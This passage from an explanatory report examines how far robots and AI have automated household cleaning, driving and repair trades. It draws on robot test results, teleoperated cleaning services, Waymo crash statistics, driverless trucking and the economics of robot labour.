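If a clean takes twenty steps and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or 82 percent. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to 36 percent. A robot would need to get about 99.7 percent of its steps right to complete nineteen out of twenty cleans without a fault.

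This calculation assumes the steps fail independently and the robot gets one attempt at each. Second attempts help a great deal. If a robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time notices every failure and retries once with the same odds, its success rate rises to 99.75 percent for each step and 95 percent for all twenty together. Amazon's picking station gained five percentage points from such corrections.

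A robot can retry a failed task only if it detects the failure and the task can still be done. It can pick up a dropped sock again, but a dropped wine glass breaks and has to be cleaned up. Reliability in a home therefore depends on which mistakes a robot makes as well as how many.

### How robots learn chores

Most of the robots in recent household tests run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in ordinary words into movements. Figure's *Helix* describes a version in which a slower neural network interprets the scene and the goal, and a faster one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

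A later version added a third network for balance and posture, which sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says the company trained this network in more than 200,000 parallel simulations to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Because the network learned from these recordings, nobody had to turn people's tacit knowledge of walking, crouching and reaching into separate rules.

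Engineers usually pretrain these models on a broad collection of data, then adapt them with demonstrations of particular chores. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

People can provide the demonstrations by steering a robot through a chore, but this is slow and ties the data to one machine. For *RDT2*, people used a hand-held device to record more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations without needing a robot in each home. Figure has trained robots on video that people record from their own point of view as they move around at home. In its *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned from such video alone to walk through cluttered homes in response to spoken commands. That result covered only navigation, which tolerates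 more error than gripping objects.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

A robot that has practised in one kitchen may be useless in another. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics. Generalisation means performing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. The company trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes. Rivière and Denain report that the model could tidy up and make beds in homes outside the training data, and that it performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. This suggests that data from about a hundred homes is enough for a robot to learn much of what a new home has in common with the others. The company's next model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

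*π0.7* (2026) describes a successor model that follows instructions for using various kitchen appliances in unfamiliar surroundings. The model also enabled one type of robot to fold laundry, though its training data included no examples of that robot doing so.

Figure ran the largest of these tests in September 2026. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robot there without new training. The robot, which ran the Helix 2.5 model, had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

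To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning that the homes and objects were new to the robot, but the company had trained the model on all three chores elsewhere.

Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, reports that the robot succeeded 67 percent of the time with beds, 62 percent with towels and 40 percent with toys. Hart concludes that the robot fails when it has to handle varied objects in a cluttered room. The rate for toys may be lower partly because the robot has to put away many of them to succeed. A robot that puts away all of 14 toys 40 percent of the time succeeds with each toy about 94 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.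 Many of the failed rooms may therefore have had only a toy or two left on the floor.

A customer would probably forgive one stray toy more readily than an unmade bed. But a customer who booked all three chores and wanted them all finished would be satisfied on only about one visit in six, if success at one chore did not affect the others. The test also left out scrubbing, bathrooms and deciding what to throw away. The robot was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed it at more than five minutes for four towels, but praised it for trying again from another angle when it failed to grasp a toy.

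Researchers also test household skills in simulation, where they can easily repeat a task. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, scoring 26 percent with partial credit included. That score is weaker evidence about cleaning than Figure's results because, as Rivière and Denain note, skills learned in simulation carry over to reality less reliably for handling objects than for navigation.

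### The services on sale in 2026

Tau Robotics opened its service to selected San Francisco households in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. The robots vacuum, clean counters and take out the rubbish. They cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reported that Tau had eight robots, used most of them for development and limited sessions to an hour. One trained operator controls each robot throughout a visit and sees through cameras on its head and wrists. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported that by December Tau usually sent two robots to a home.

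Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a test of the service by a reporter from MIT Technology Review, who did not at first identify as a journalist. On the first visit the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau said heat had shut down the operator's equipment, and did not charge for the visit. The second clean went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The report called the robots thorough but slow. Tau had by then completed only a couple of hundred cleans, and it charged $60 for a weekly visit from two robots or $100 for a single visit.

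Tau's founders have given different accounts of how much human help the robots need. Koch told CBS News that humans mostly directed where the robots vacuumed, while his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl later told MIT Technology Review that the robots could already vacuum and mop without human help. The software may have improved between the two interviews, or a robot may be able to push a vacuum cleaner unaided once a person has chosen where to clean.

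Gatsby, the other San Francisco service, sent a robot to its first paying customer on May 14, 2026. It charges $150 to clean an apartment, which Hart places at the low end of what professional cleaners charge. Gatsby takes bookings through an app and sends robots built by other companies. It is unclear whether the robots work on their own, because Hart does not say who controls them. Full autonomy seems unlikely, because four months after Gatsby's launch, Figure's robot still failed 44 percent of its trials on three chores it had trained for, and cleaning a whole apartment involves many more.

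Households can also order a humanoid robot, Neo, from the robotics company 1X. The Jerusalem Post reported a price of $20,000 or $500 a month, with US deliveries due in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. For complicated chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset would take over the robot and its cameras. Robohub later reported that 1X had announced a software update meant to reduce this involvement. In November 2026 Hart still called deliveries a target and expected Neo to arrive with limited autonomy.

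Hubei Giga World Robot, a company in Wuhan, China, announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary homes, to begin in the third quarter of 2026. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot cooks eggs, cleans a toilet and hangs out the washing. More than 2,000 people wrote in to volunteer, including a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning. The company says that its robot works independently and adapts when somebody moves the furniture. If the company publishes the failures, a trial in 100 households would test that claim much better than a video does.

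### What teleoperation reveals about the obstacle

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can help separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its controller. An experiment could compare a person cleaning a room, the same person cleaning it through a robot, and the robot cleaning it alone. Any loss of performance between the first and second cases comes from the robot's body and the remote link. The second and third cases use the same body and differ only in the controller.

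Dalvi argues that the difficulty lies mostly in software, since people can already do such chores quite easily by controlling robots. Tau's service supports much of the argument. Its robots have claw-like, 3D-printed hands, yet with a person in control they can clean a home thoroughly enough for some customers to book them. Koch said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI could not fully control a humanoid on its own. So the same robots can do much less of the work when software replaces the person.

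The operators are slow and clumsy too, so "quite easily" overstates the case. Part of the reason is that a remote operator may have only camera images to go by, while a person washing a glass by hand can feel it begin to slip. Operators can compensate by moving carefully and drawing on a lifetime of handling glasses. A model that learns from the same images has no such experience, so poor touch may hurt the software more. Better sensors are on the way. The Decoder reports that the fingertips of Figure's newest robot detect forces as light as three grams, and that cameras in its palms can see objects out of view of its head.

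Both a robot's body and its controller limit its speed. Rivière and Denain found that household robots took two to ten times as long as people. They consider this a minor problem for an owner who is out at work while the robot folds the laundry, but a service that rents out robots by the hour can't ignore it.

A skilled controller helps least with safety. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look. They can fall over, and they may thrash about as they try to get up. Tau's operators can shut a robot down by making it lie on the floor, which reduces the danger, but the machine is still heavy. Software adds another risk. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, John Black of Brain Corp, which makes robots for narrow tasks such as floor cleaning,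 says that the new models do not always behave the same way twice. He considers them "nowhere close" to safe enough.

The evidence suggests that control is the main obstacle to robots doing simple chores in homes without stairs, and that a robot's body matters more for delicate objects, fast work and rooms with children. As in the warehouse, human help lets a company use robots before they can do the whole job.

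The cleaning is then still human work, but the worker does it remotely. With two robots and one operator for each, an hour's visit from Tau uses two hours of human labour, so the service has probably not saved any labour yet. Koch's operators work from a central location, but a company with a good enough connection could hire operators in another city or country.

Customers also give up some privacy. Tau trains its models on the video from each visit, including unblurred faces, and customers cannot opt out of the recording. They can ask Tau to delete the footage afterwards, but the company cannot remove its effect from a model already trained on it. Its robots enter bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer agrees when booking.

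### How soon robots could clean alone

Goldberg expects useful household robots to take at least another ten years, partly because too little data exists to train them. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* quotes him as saying in 2025 that large language models learned from 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoid robots held about one year.

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, has called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". He argues that a video of a hand at work records where the fingers go but not what they feel, so a robot trained on years of cleaning videos might still not learn how hard to press.

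Robot companies have responded by collecting data on a much larger scale. Tau collects training video from every clean, but its service alone will not close Goldberg's gap. The company hopes to do 1,000 cleans a week in San Francisco by 2027. If two robots worked for an hour on each clean, they would record about 12 years of video annually. Index, Figure's programme for recording people, is far larger. According to 腾讯科技, it gathers about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate it would collect a year's worth in about four hours, but would still need almost half a century to reach 100,000 years.

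Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models did, and Figure's test gives some reason to think recordings of people can replace some of the data from robots. The company compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but no pretraining on Index. Helix 2.5 succeeded 56 percent of the time, and the other model 9 percent. This is strong evidence that data from people helps robots, which weakens the objection that only data from robots counts. It does much less to answer Brooks, because picking up toys and folding towels require little force. A test of scrubbing burnt pans would address his point more directly.

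Figure's test also addressed some of Goldberg's complaints about robot videos. He told ABC News in July that viewers could not tell whether a company had sped up the video, hidden a human operator or arranged the room to suit the machine. He also said picking objects up off the floor was still a challenge for robots. Two months later, Figure published about four hours of video from homes the robot had not entered before. But Figure chose the chores and ran the test itself, so customers would learn more from an independent trial in occupied homes.

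The forecasts are closer together than the rhetoric suggests. Koch expects to phase out Tau's operators around 2028 or 2029. Zornitsa Todorova, an analyst at Barclays, told CBS News that meaningful adoption of humanoids would take at least five years, and Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center expects them to spread to ordinary Chinese homes over five years and beyond. Koch and Huang have robots to promote, but even Huang expects them to reach expensive housing developments and care homes first.

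In an older survey, *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi, Hertog and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 household and care tasks. On average, the experts predicted that 39 percent of the time spent on a task would be automatable within ten years. Male experts in Japan were notably pessimistic about automation, which the researchers linked to the unequal division of housework there. Forecasts about chores may therefore depend partly on how familiar the forecaster is with them.

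### What an hour of robot cleaning costs

A robot that can clean still has to compete with a cleaner's price. Suppose a $50,000 robot lasts three years and works 30 paid hours a week for 50 weeks a year. Over those 4,500 hours, the machine costs about $11 an hour. If an operator earning $20 an hour controls one robot, the total is $31 an hour, slightly more than Tau's original price, before transport, repairs, insurance or breakages. If one operator can look after five robots, the total falls to $15 an hour.

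These figures are the cost of an hour of a robot's time. A robot that is slower than a person gets less cleaning done in that hour, so the table shows what it would cost a company to get as much cleaning done as a person does in an hour.

| | Robot as fast as a person | Half as fast | A third as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per robot | $31 | $62 | $93 |
| One operator per five robots | $15 | $30 | $45 |
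| No operator | $11 | $22 | $33 |

If a human cleaner charges $35 an hour, a robot working at a third of human speed barely breaks even, even if it needs no operator. At half speed, it can compete if one operator can manage five machines. Speed and independence can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a company could make money without perfecting either.

One operator can supervise five robots without frequent delays only if each robot rarely needs help. If each needs help a fifth of the time, at random, there is enough work for exactly one operator, but two or more robots will need help at the same moment about 26 percent of the time, and some will have to wait in customers' kitchens. If each needs help only a twentieth of the time, these overlaps occur about 2 percent of the time.

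Cheaper robots would lower the hourly cost. The Wuhan company's survey found that people would accept a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,400 to $15,000). Over 4,500 hours, a robot at that price would cost $1.60 to $3.30 an hour, and almost all the remaining expense would be the operator. But a household that buys its own robot will seldom use it for that many hours. A Neo subscription at $500 a month costs more than three of Gatsby's $150 visits.

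Cheap human labour delays the adoption of cleaning robots because it lowers the price they have to beat. Where a cleaner charges $5 an hour, even a fully independent $50,000 robot working at human speed would be more than twice as expensive. The same robot could be well worth buying in San Francisco but not in a city with low wages. The price to beat can also change within a city, for instance if people who lose office jobs take up cleaning and push down what cleaners charge.

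Low wages abroad can delay autonomous cleaning robots even in countries where cleaners are expensive. A remote operator who earns $4 an hour and controls one robot costs as much per robot as an operator who earns $20 an hour and looks after five. A company that can hire the cheaper operators could therefore offer robot cleaning at a profit with much less capable software, and would have less reason to pay for improvements that would make the operators unnecessary.

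## Driving

In September 2026, driverless taxis gave more than 1.5 million rides in California alone, while household robots still could not clean a whole home by themselves. Unlike a car, which has to reach its destination without touching anything, a cleaning robot has to touch almost everything in a room. The economists' table of 2003 had listed both truck driving and janitorial work as likely to stay human, and Polanyi himself had used driving as an example of tacit knowledge.

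### The left turn

Autor and colleagues expected on-board computers to direct taxis, but not to steer them through traffic. Two of them, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, illustrated the difficulty in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* with the example of turning left across oncoming traffic. So many factors affect this manoeuvre that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. The driver has to judge how fast the approaching cars are moving, guess whether one is about to slow down, watch for pedestrians on the far side, and go before the gap closes.

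In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered less than eight miles of a course of more than 140. Five vehicles finished the next year's race. Google began its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The Phoenix service opened 15 years after vehicles first finished the desert race.

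Autor examined the Google car about halfway through that period. It found its way mainly by comparing its sensor readings with its hand-made map, which showed every road, signal and sign. It could brake or steer around an obstacle, but if the road differed from the map, perhaps because a police officer was directing traffic where the map showed a signal, the car prompted its human operator to take over. Autor thought it was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks" than to a flexible human driver.

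That comparison suits staying in a lane better than turning left. A map can record the shape of a junction and who has the right of way, but not the oncoming cars that make the turn difficult.

### How a driverless car makes the turn

Designs vary, but a typical driverless car goes through three stages many times a second.

The first is perception. The car carries cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Neural networks combine the readings into a list of nearby objects, with the position, size and speed of each. They learn to do this from recordings in which people have marked the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Having several kinds of sensor helps when one works badly. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, reported in its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that its sensors could see through dense dust at twice the range of cameras. The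 software also matches kerbs and other fixed features to the map to locate the car much more precisely than satellite navigation can.

The second stage is prediction, in which a model estimates several paths each moving object might take over the next few seconds and how likely each path is. An oncoming van, for example, might keep going, slow down or turn. Every recording shows what the objects did next, so the same data can be used to train the model and to check its predictions.

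In the third stage, planning, the software compares possible movements, such as going now, creeping forward or waiting for the van to pass. It rejects those that break traffic rules or risk a collision, scores the rest for progress and comfort, and sends the best one to the steering, accelerator and brakes. New readings arrive a fraction of a second later, so the car can abandon the turn if the van speeds up. Some newer designs use one large neural network for most of these stages.

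Engineers can build a car that turns left without discovering the full set of rules for doing so. They can write down the simple rules, such as stopping at a red light, and the car learns from examples how other people are likely to move. Mapping is a cheap form of environmental control, because a company can describe a road to its cars without rebuilding it.

People help when the software cannot resolve a situation. In remote assistance, a person advises the car from a distance, for example on how to get past a blocked lane. The software continues to drive, unlike in teleoperation, where the person drives. Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles.

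If each stop took five minutes of somebody's time, an average of about six people would have been busy at any moment. Waymo would need more staff to cover busy periods, but its San Francisco and Los Angeles fleets had more than 2,100 cars combined, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). Tau's cleaning service, by contrast, needs a full-time operator for every robot.

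### Rides and crashes

Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, 50 percent more than a year earlier by Hubbard's calculation. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the number of cities at 14. The estimates Herger lists add up to more than 3,600 cars.

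Comparing these cars' crashes with those of human drivers is difficult because companies had to report even a scrape, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the two more comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the company reports for *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. From these, they kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They also kept the cases they were unsure about, which biased the comparison against the automated cars.

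Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles. The figures leave out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
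| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Side-on or angled collisions | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The overall reduction is too large to be chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The injury figure partly reflects that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The study provides little evidence about deaths, because Waymo had no fatal crashes and would have had only about one over the same distance at the human rate.

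Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. At junctions, where Levy and Murnane expected machines to struggle, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and identifies the ones it counted, so other researchers can check them.

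Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate that Waymo's cars have 35 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two count different kinds of crash and use different human drivers as the benchmark. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself. Waymo adjusted its benchmark to match the places where its cars drove most. If those streets are more dangerous than average, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

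These results apply to one company. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 after another vehicle had knocked the person into its path. Both companies' self-driving programmes have since ended.

### Trucks on a few highways

Driverless trucks have spread more slowly than driverless taxis, even though long-distance trucking looks simple to automate. Most of it involves following a known route down a highway, as Paxton points out in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Aurora had only 10 driverless trucks in December 2025, and its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says it then reduced the fleet to test new routes and prepare new hardware. The earlier trucks carried an observer at a partner's request, but Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said the next generation would not need one.

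In February Aurora (2026) announced a network of 10 driverless routes, including one of 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. That trip takes about 17 hours at 60 miles an hour, and US rules generally let a truck driver drive for only 11 hours before a long rest. Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, according to Paxton. That is less than a hundredth of the distance in the IIHS study and far too little to compare crash rates usefully. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) reported that Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Volvo and its partners have also started a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

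### Why driving came before cleaning

Driving may have been easier to automate than other manual work because it needs few movements. Software controls a car mainly through the steering, accelerator and brakes, and never has to grip anything. A humanoid robot must coordinate dozens of joints and press on objects with the right force. Similarly, robots carried Amazon's shelves for years before they could pick goods from them, and robot vacuums were common long before any robot could tidy a living room. But cars had the same three controls in 2004, so simple controls cannot explain why driverless taxis took until 2020.

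The amount of recorded driving helps explain the timing. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 250 years of driving, while the largest humanoid dataset in 2025 held about one year of data. Driving data is also easier to use, because a driver operates the same controls the software will later use. A car can therefore record exact demonstrations during an ordinary journey, whereas a person washing dishes does not provide them for a robot with different hands.

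However, most of Waymo's driverless miles came after its launch. Teoh and colleagues cite company figures showing 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Test drives with a person on board supplied earlier data, but the large driverless record did not exist when the service began, so it could have helped the service improve and spread but not launch.

The third explanation is that a driverless vehicle saves a lot of wages. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora hopes to charge haulage companies more than $0.85 a mile for its automated driver. A truck that made the 1,000-mile run 250 times a year would earn Aurora over $210,000 a year. A cleaning robot that worked 1,500 paid hours a year at $35 an hour would earn $52,500, even if it were as fast as a person.

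This helps explain why investors kept paying for development. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 and $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $2 million. Driverless trucks came after driverless taxis, though wages alone would probably have put trucks first. This may be because a car that can't handle a situation on a city street can slow down and wait for help, while a vehicle that stops on a highway is a hazard. Waymo also added freeways late, and in 2026 it stopped using them for more than two months.

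Driving's small number of controls seems to best explain why it was automated before cleaning, because the same pattern appears in warehouses and homes. Machine learning and recorded driving data then made automation possible, and the potential savings on wages justified the long wait.

### Does slow expansion support the old view?

A sceptic can reply that driverless cars still run on Autor's invisible tracks. Someone who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive in Denver the next day, but Waymo opens one city at a time. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the safety record comes only from urban roads the company had already mapped. The 12 service areas whose sizes Herger lists cover about 1,500 square miles, or about 0.05 percent of the land in the 48 contiguous US states. Waymo also gave 3 percent fewer rides in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and 47.9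 percent of its miles there had no passenger on board.

The need for preparation supports part of the old view, but expansion is getting faster. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company took six months to go from invited riders in Dallas to a service open to everyone. The same step took about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, according to a later post on *From the road* (2026). In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported a one-week expansion equal to about a sixth of the area in Herger's list. Some of the remaining delay has little to do with driving skill, since a company also needs cars, depots and permits.

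The cars' performance in newer cities is stronger evidence against the sceptic. If they relied mainly on local preparation, they should do worse where they have driven less. Yet Waymo reports 87 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles, and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix, where they had driven 92 million. The cars need a map of each city, but their ability to predict other road users seems to carry over from one city to another.

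### The work that remains

People still do nearly all the driving outside the mapped areas and much of the driving in bad weather. By late 2025, Aurora had tested its trucks in dust storms and was preparing them for rain and strong wind, but its routes are in the southern United States, where snow is rare. Mapping may become less of an obstacle. Aurora says it can now automatically map the way to new customers' sites, which would let its trucks go beyond terminals near the highway.

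Drivers also do work other than driving. Truck drivers inspect the vehicle, connect trailers, secure loads and sometimes help to unload them. Taxi drivers lift suitcases and help frail passengers to the door. A driverless fleet also needs people to clean and repair the vehicles and recover those that get stuck. Driving may be the easier part of a parcel courier's job, which also involves finding the right box in the van, carrying it past gates and dogs, and climbing stairs.

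## Plumbing, wiring and other repair work

A plumber called to a damp wall in an old house must be able to work in awkward places and have the experience to guess where the water is coming from. Economists expected either requirement to protect a job from automation, so repair trades, which have both, should be among the safest. These trades also don't fit the forecast that the surviving jobs would be mostly at the top and bottom of the pay scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, an official guide to the occupation, lists median pay of $63,190 a year. That is about a quarter more than the median for all US workers, and entry usually requires only a high school diploma.

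### Following one leak

A plumber tracing a leak first asks when the damp patch grows. A patch that grows after someone showers suggests a leaking waste pipe or bad tiling, one that grows all day suggests a pipe under pressure, and one that grows after rain may be a job for a roofer. If the water meter keeps turning when every tap is closed, a supply pipe is probably losing water. Even then, the hole may be some distance from the patch, because water runs along pipes and timbers before it drips.

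Next the plumber has to cut into the wall without hitting a cable, and keep the hole small because somebody will have to repair it. The pipe inside may be steel, with threads so corroded that unscrewing one joint cracks the next. New copper pipe needs an adapter, since the two metals corrode where they touch. If there is no room to turn a wrench, the plumber may assemble a short section on the floor and slide it in. The plumber then turns the water back on and checks the joints before closing the wall. If the pipe leaks again a week later, the customer can call the same plumber.

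A chatbot can already ask the opening questions and suggest causes from a photograph of the stain. But the photograph does not show the pipe, and the plumber does some of the diagnosis while working on it. If a joint starts to give in the wrong way, the plumber knows to stop and cut the pipe further back.

### Why repair varies more than production

The factory robots that Autor described fit windscreens only to new cars. A technician replacing a broken windscreen has to remove what is left of it, prepare the frame and fit the new one. Only the fitting resembles what the robots do, and the technician has to do it on a frame that has been in use for years.

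New products of the same model are nearly identical, but they wear out and break in different ways. Two houses built to the same plan in 1950 may since have had different leaks, extensions and amateur repairs, with no record of them. A car factory can spread the cost of programming a robot over thousands of identical windscreens, while a plumber may never meet the same combination of pipe, damage and access again. Similarly, wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining equipment in an existing one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because the wires are easier to reach during construction.

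A robot plumber would need better hands than household robots have, and its price would have to be low enough for a few hours' work to cover. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, argued that such a machine would be "seriously expensive", and that AI would instead make skilled manual workers more productive and better paid. AIER assumed that workers would keep the benefit, which depends partly on whether AI also makes their experience less scarce.

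### Guidance for inexperienced hands

Plumbers' jobs are protected by the experience and the manual work they require, but AI could replace the experience without being able to do the manual work. If a beginner could use a phone to find out where to cut and which adapter to buy, a person would still have to do the repair, but might not need twenty years of practice, and some customers might do it themselves.

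Autor gave a reason to doubt this in 2014. He expected plumbers, electricians and car mechanics to keep their jobs because employers could not separate the technical knowledge from the rest of the work without a large drop in quality. His example of such a separation was a software helpline whose staff know only what is on their screens, which makes the technician "a mouthpiece, not a problem solver". A novice following a chatbot's instructions is in a similar position, although the chatbot, unlike the helpline's script, can answer questions nobody anticipated.

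There is little evidence on this question from real repair jobs. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an AI agent guided 20 people through a physical repair with several steps, and 19 completed it. Participants took about 20 conversational turns on average, more than the task required, partly because they asked for clarification and had trouble with the crocodile clips. The experiment shows that conversation can get most people through a repair whose steps are known in advance, but a plumber often has to work out the steps after opening the wall.

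INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a much larger trial of guidance for manual workers outside the trades, involving nearly 6,000 people who collect groceries for customers of Instacart, a delivery company. Researchers randomly chose which workers received AI directions to the products. Workers with the directions picked 3.29 percent faster and had 3.83 percent lower refund rates. Less experienced workers relied more on the directions but did not consistently do better. Experienced workers were better at combining the advice with their own judgement, especially on complicated trips.

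A plumber worried about novices with phones would fear the opposite result. The result also differs from some findings in office work, where AI has passed experts' methods on to beginners. But knowing where to find an item in a store is a small part of an experienced tradesperson's knowledge, and a shopper who goes to the wrong shelf loses only a minute or two. A more useful trial would give some apprentices an AI guide and others only manuals and videos, then compare how many of their repairs failed within a year.

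Bourne AI, a company that promotes AI guidance for the trades, surveyed 1,000 skilled workers in the United States and Europe in mid-2026. Plumbing & Mechanical's *New Survey Reveals the Job Tradespeople Most Want AI to Solve* (2026) reports that about a third had tried a consumer chatbot on the job, as had 42 percent of those in building services such as plumbing, heating and electrical work. Workers still most often got past a difficulty by asking a colleague or supervisor, as 60.5 percent did. When no quick answer was available, 28 percent relied on their best judgement and risked having to redo the work.

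Those answers describe habits and hopes, so they are not evidence that AI reduces mistakes. They also indicate that workers currently pass on experience when one interrupts another to ask a question. If a chatbot answers some of those questions, the senior worker has more time for other jobs, but the junior worker relies on the senior one a little less.

Christopher Stanton, an economist at Harvard, expects the gain to matter more. In ServiceMag's *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades*, he said that AI "isn't going to turn a screw anytime soon" in the untidy places where technicians do repairs. He compared AI to a mentor beside the worker, and thought its help with administration could make some technicians productive enough to open their own shops. Both effects could occur together, since AI could help an experienced electrician run a business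 and also help new competitors.

AI may also take over some of the checking. *RealityBench* (2026) tests how well AI models judge the photographs that electricians, solar installers and other technicians take to document their work. One task calls for a picture of a tape measure running from the roof surface up to the frame of a solar panel, with a legible number where the tape crosses the frame. A model that judged such pictures reliably could save a supervisor a trip, but someone would still have to climb onto the roof to take the measurement.

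### Making the building easier for machines

Engineers do not need a robot that can imitate a plumber if they can make plumbing easier to install and repair. In a factory, workers or machines can build a complete bathroom, with its pipes and wires already in the walls, at a bench where everything is within reach. A crane then lifts it into a new hotel or hospital, and a plumber on site makes a few connections. Replaceable parts simplify repairs. A person can change the cartridge inside a modern tap without knowing why the old one failed, and push-fit connectors join pipes without solder. Builders could also put pipes behind removable panels, with standard joints that a simple robot could reach.

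This is another case of environmental control, which the robots already working on building sites depend on. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings at positions taken from a digital plan of the building. A machine from Dusty Robotics prints the plan at full size on the bare floor to show workers where the walls and pipes go. TyBot, from Advanced Construction Robotics, ties together the steel bars that reinforce bridge decks. Each repeats one task many times across an open surface in a new structure, while people still hang the pipes, put up the walls and lay the steel.

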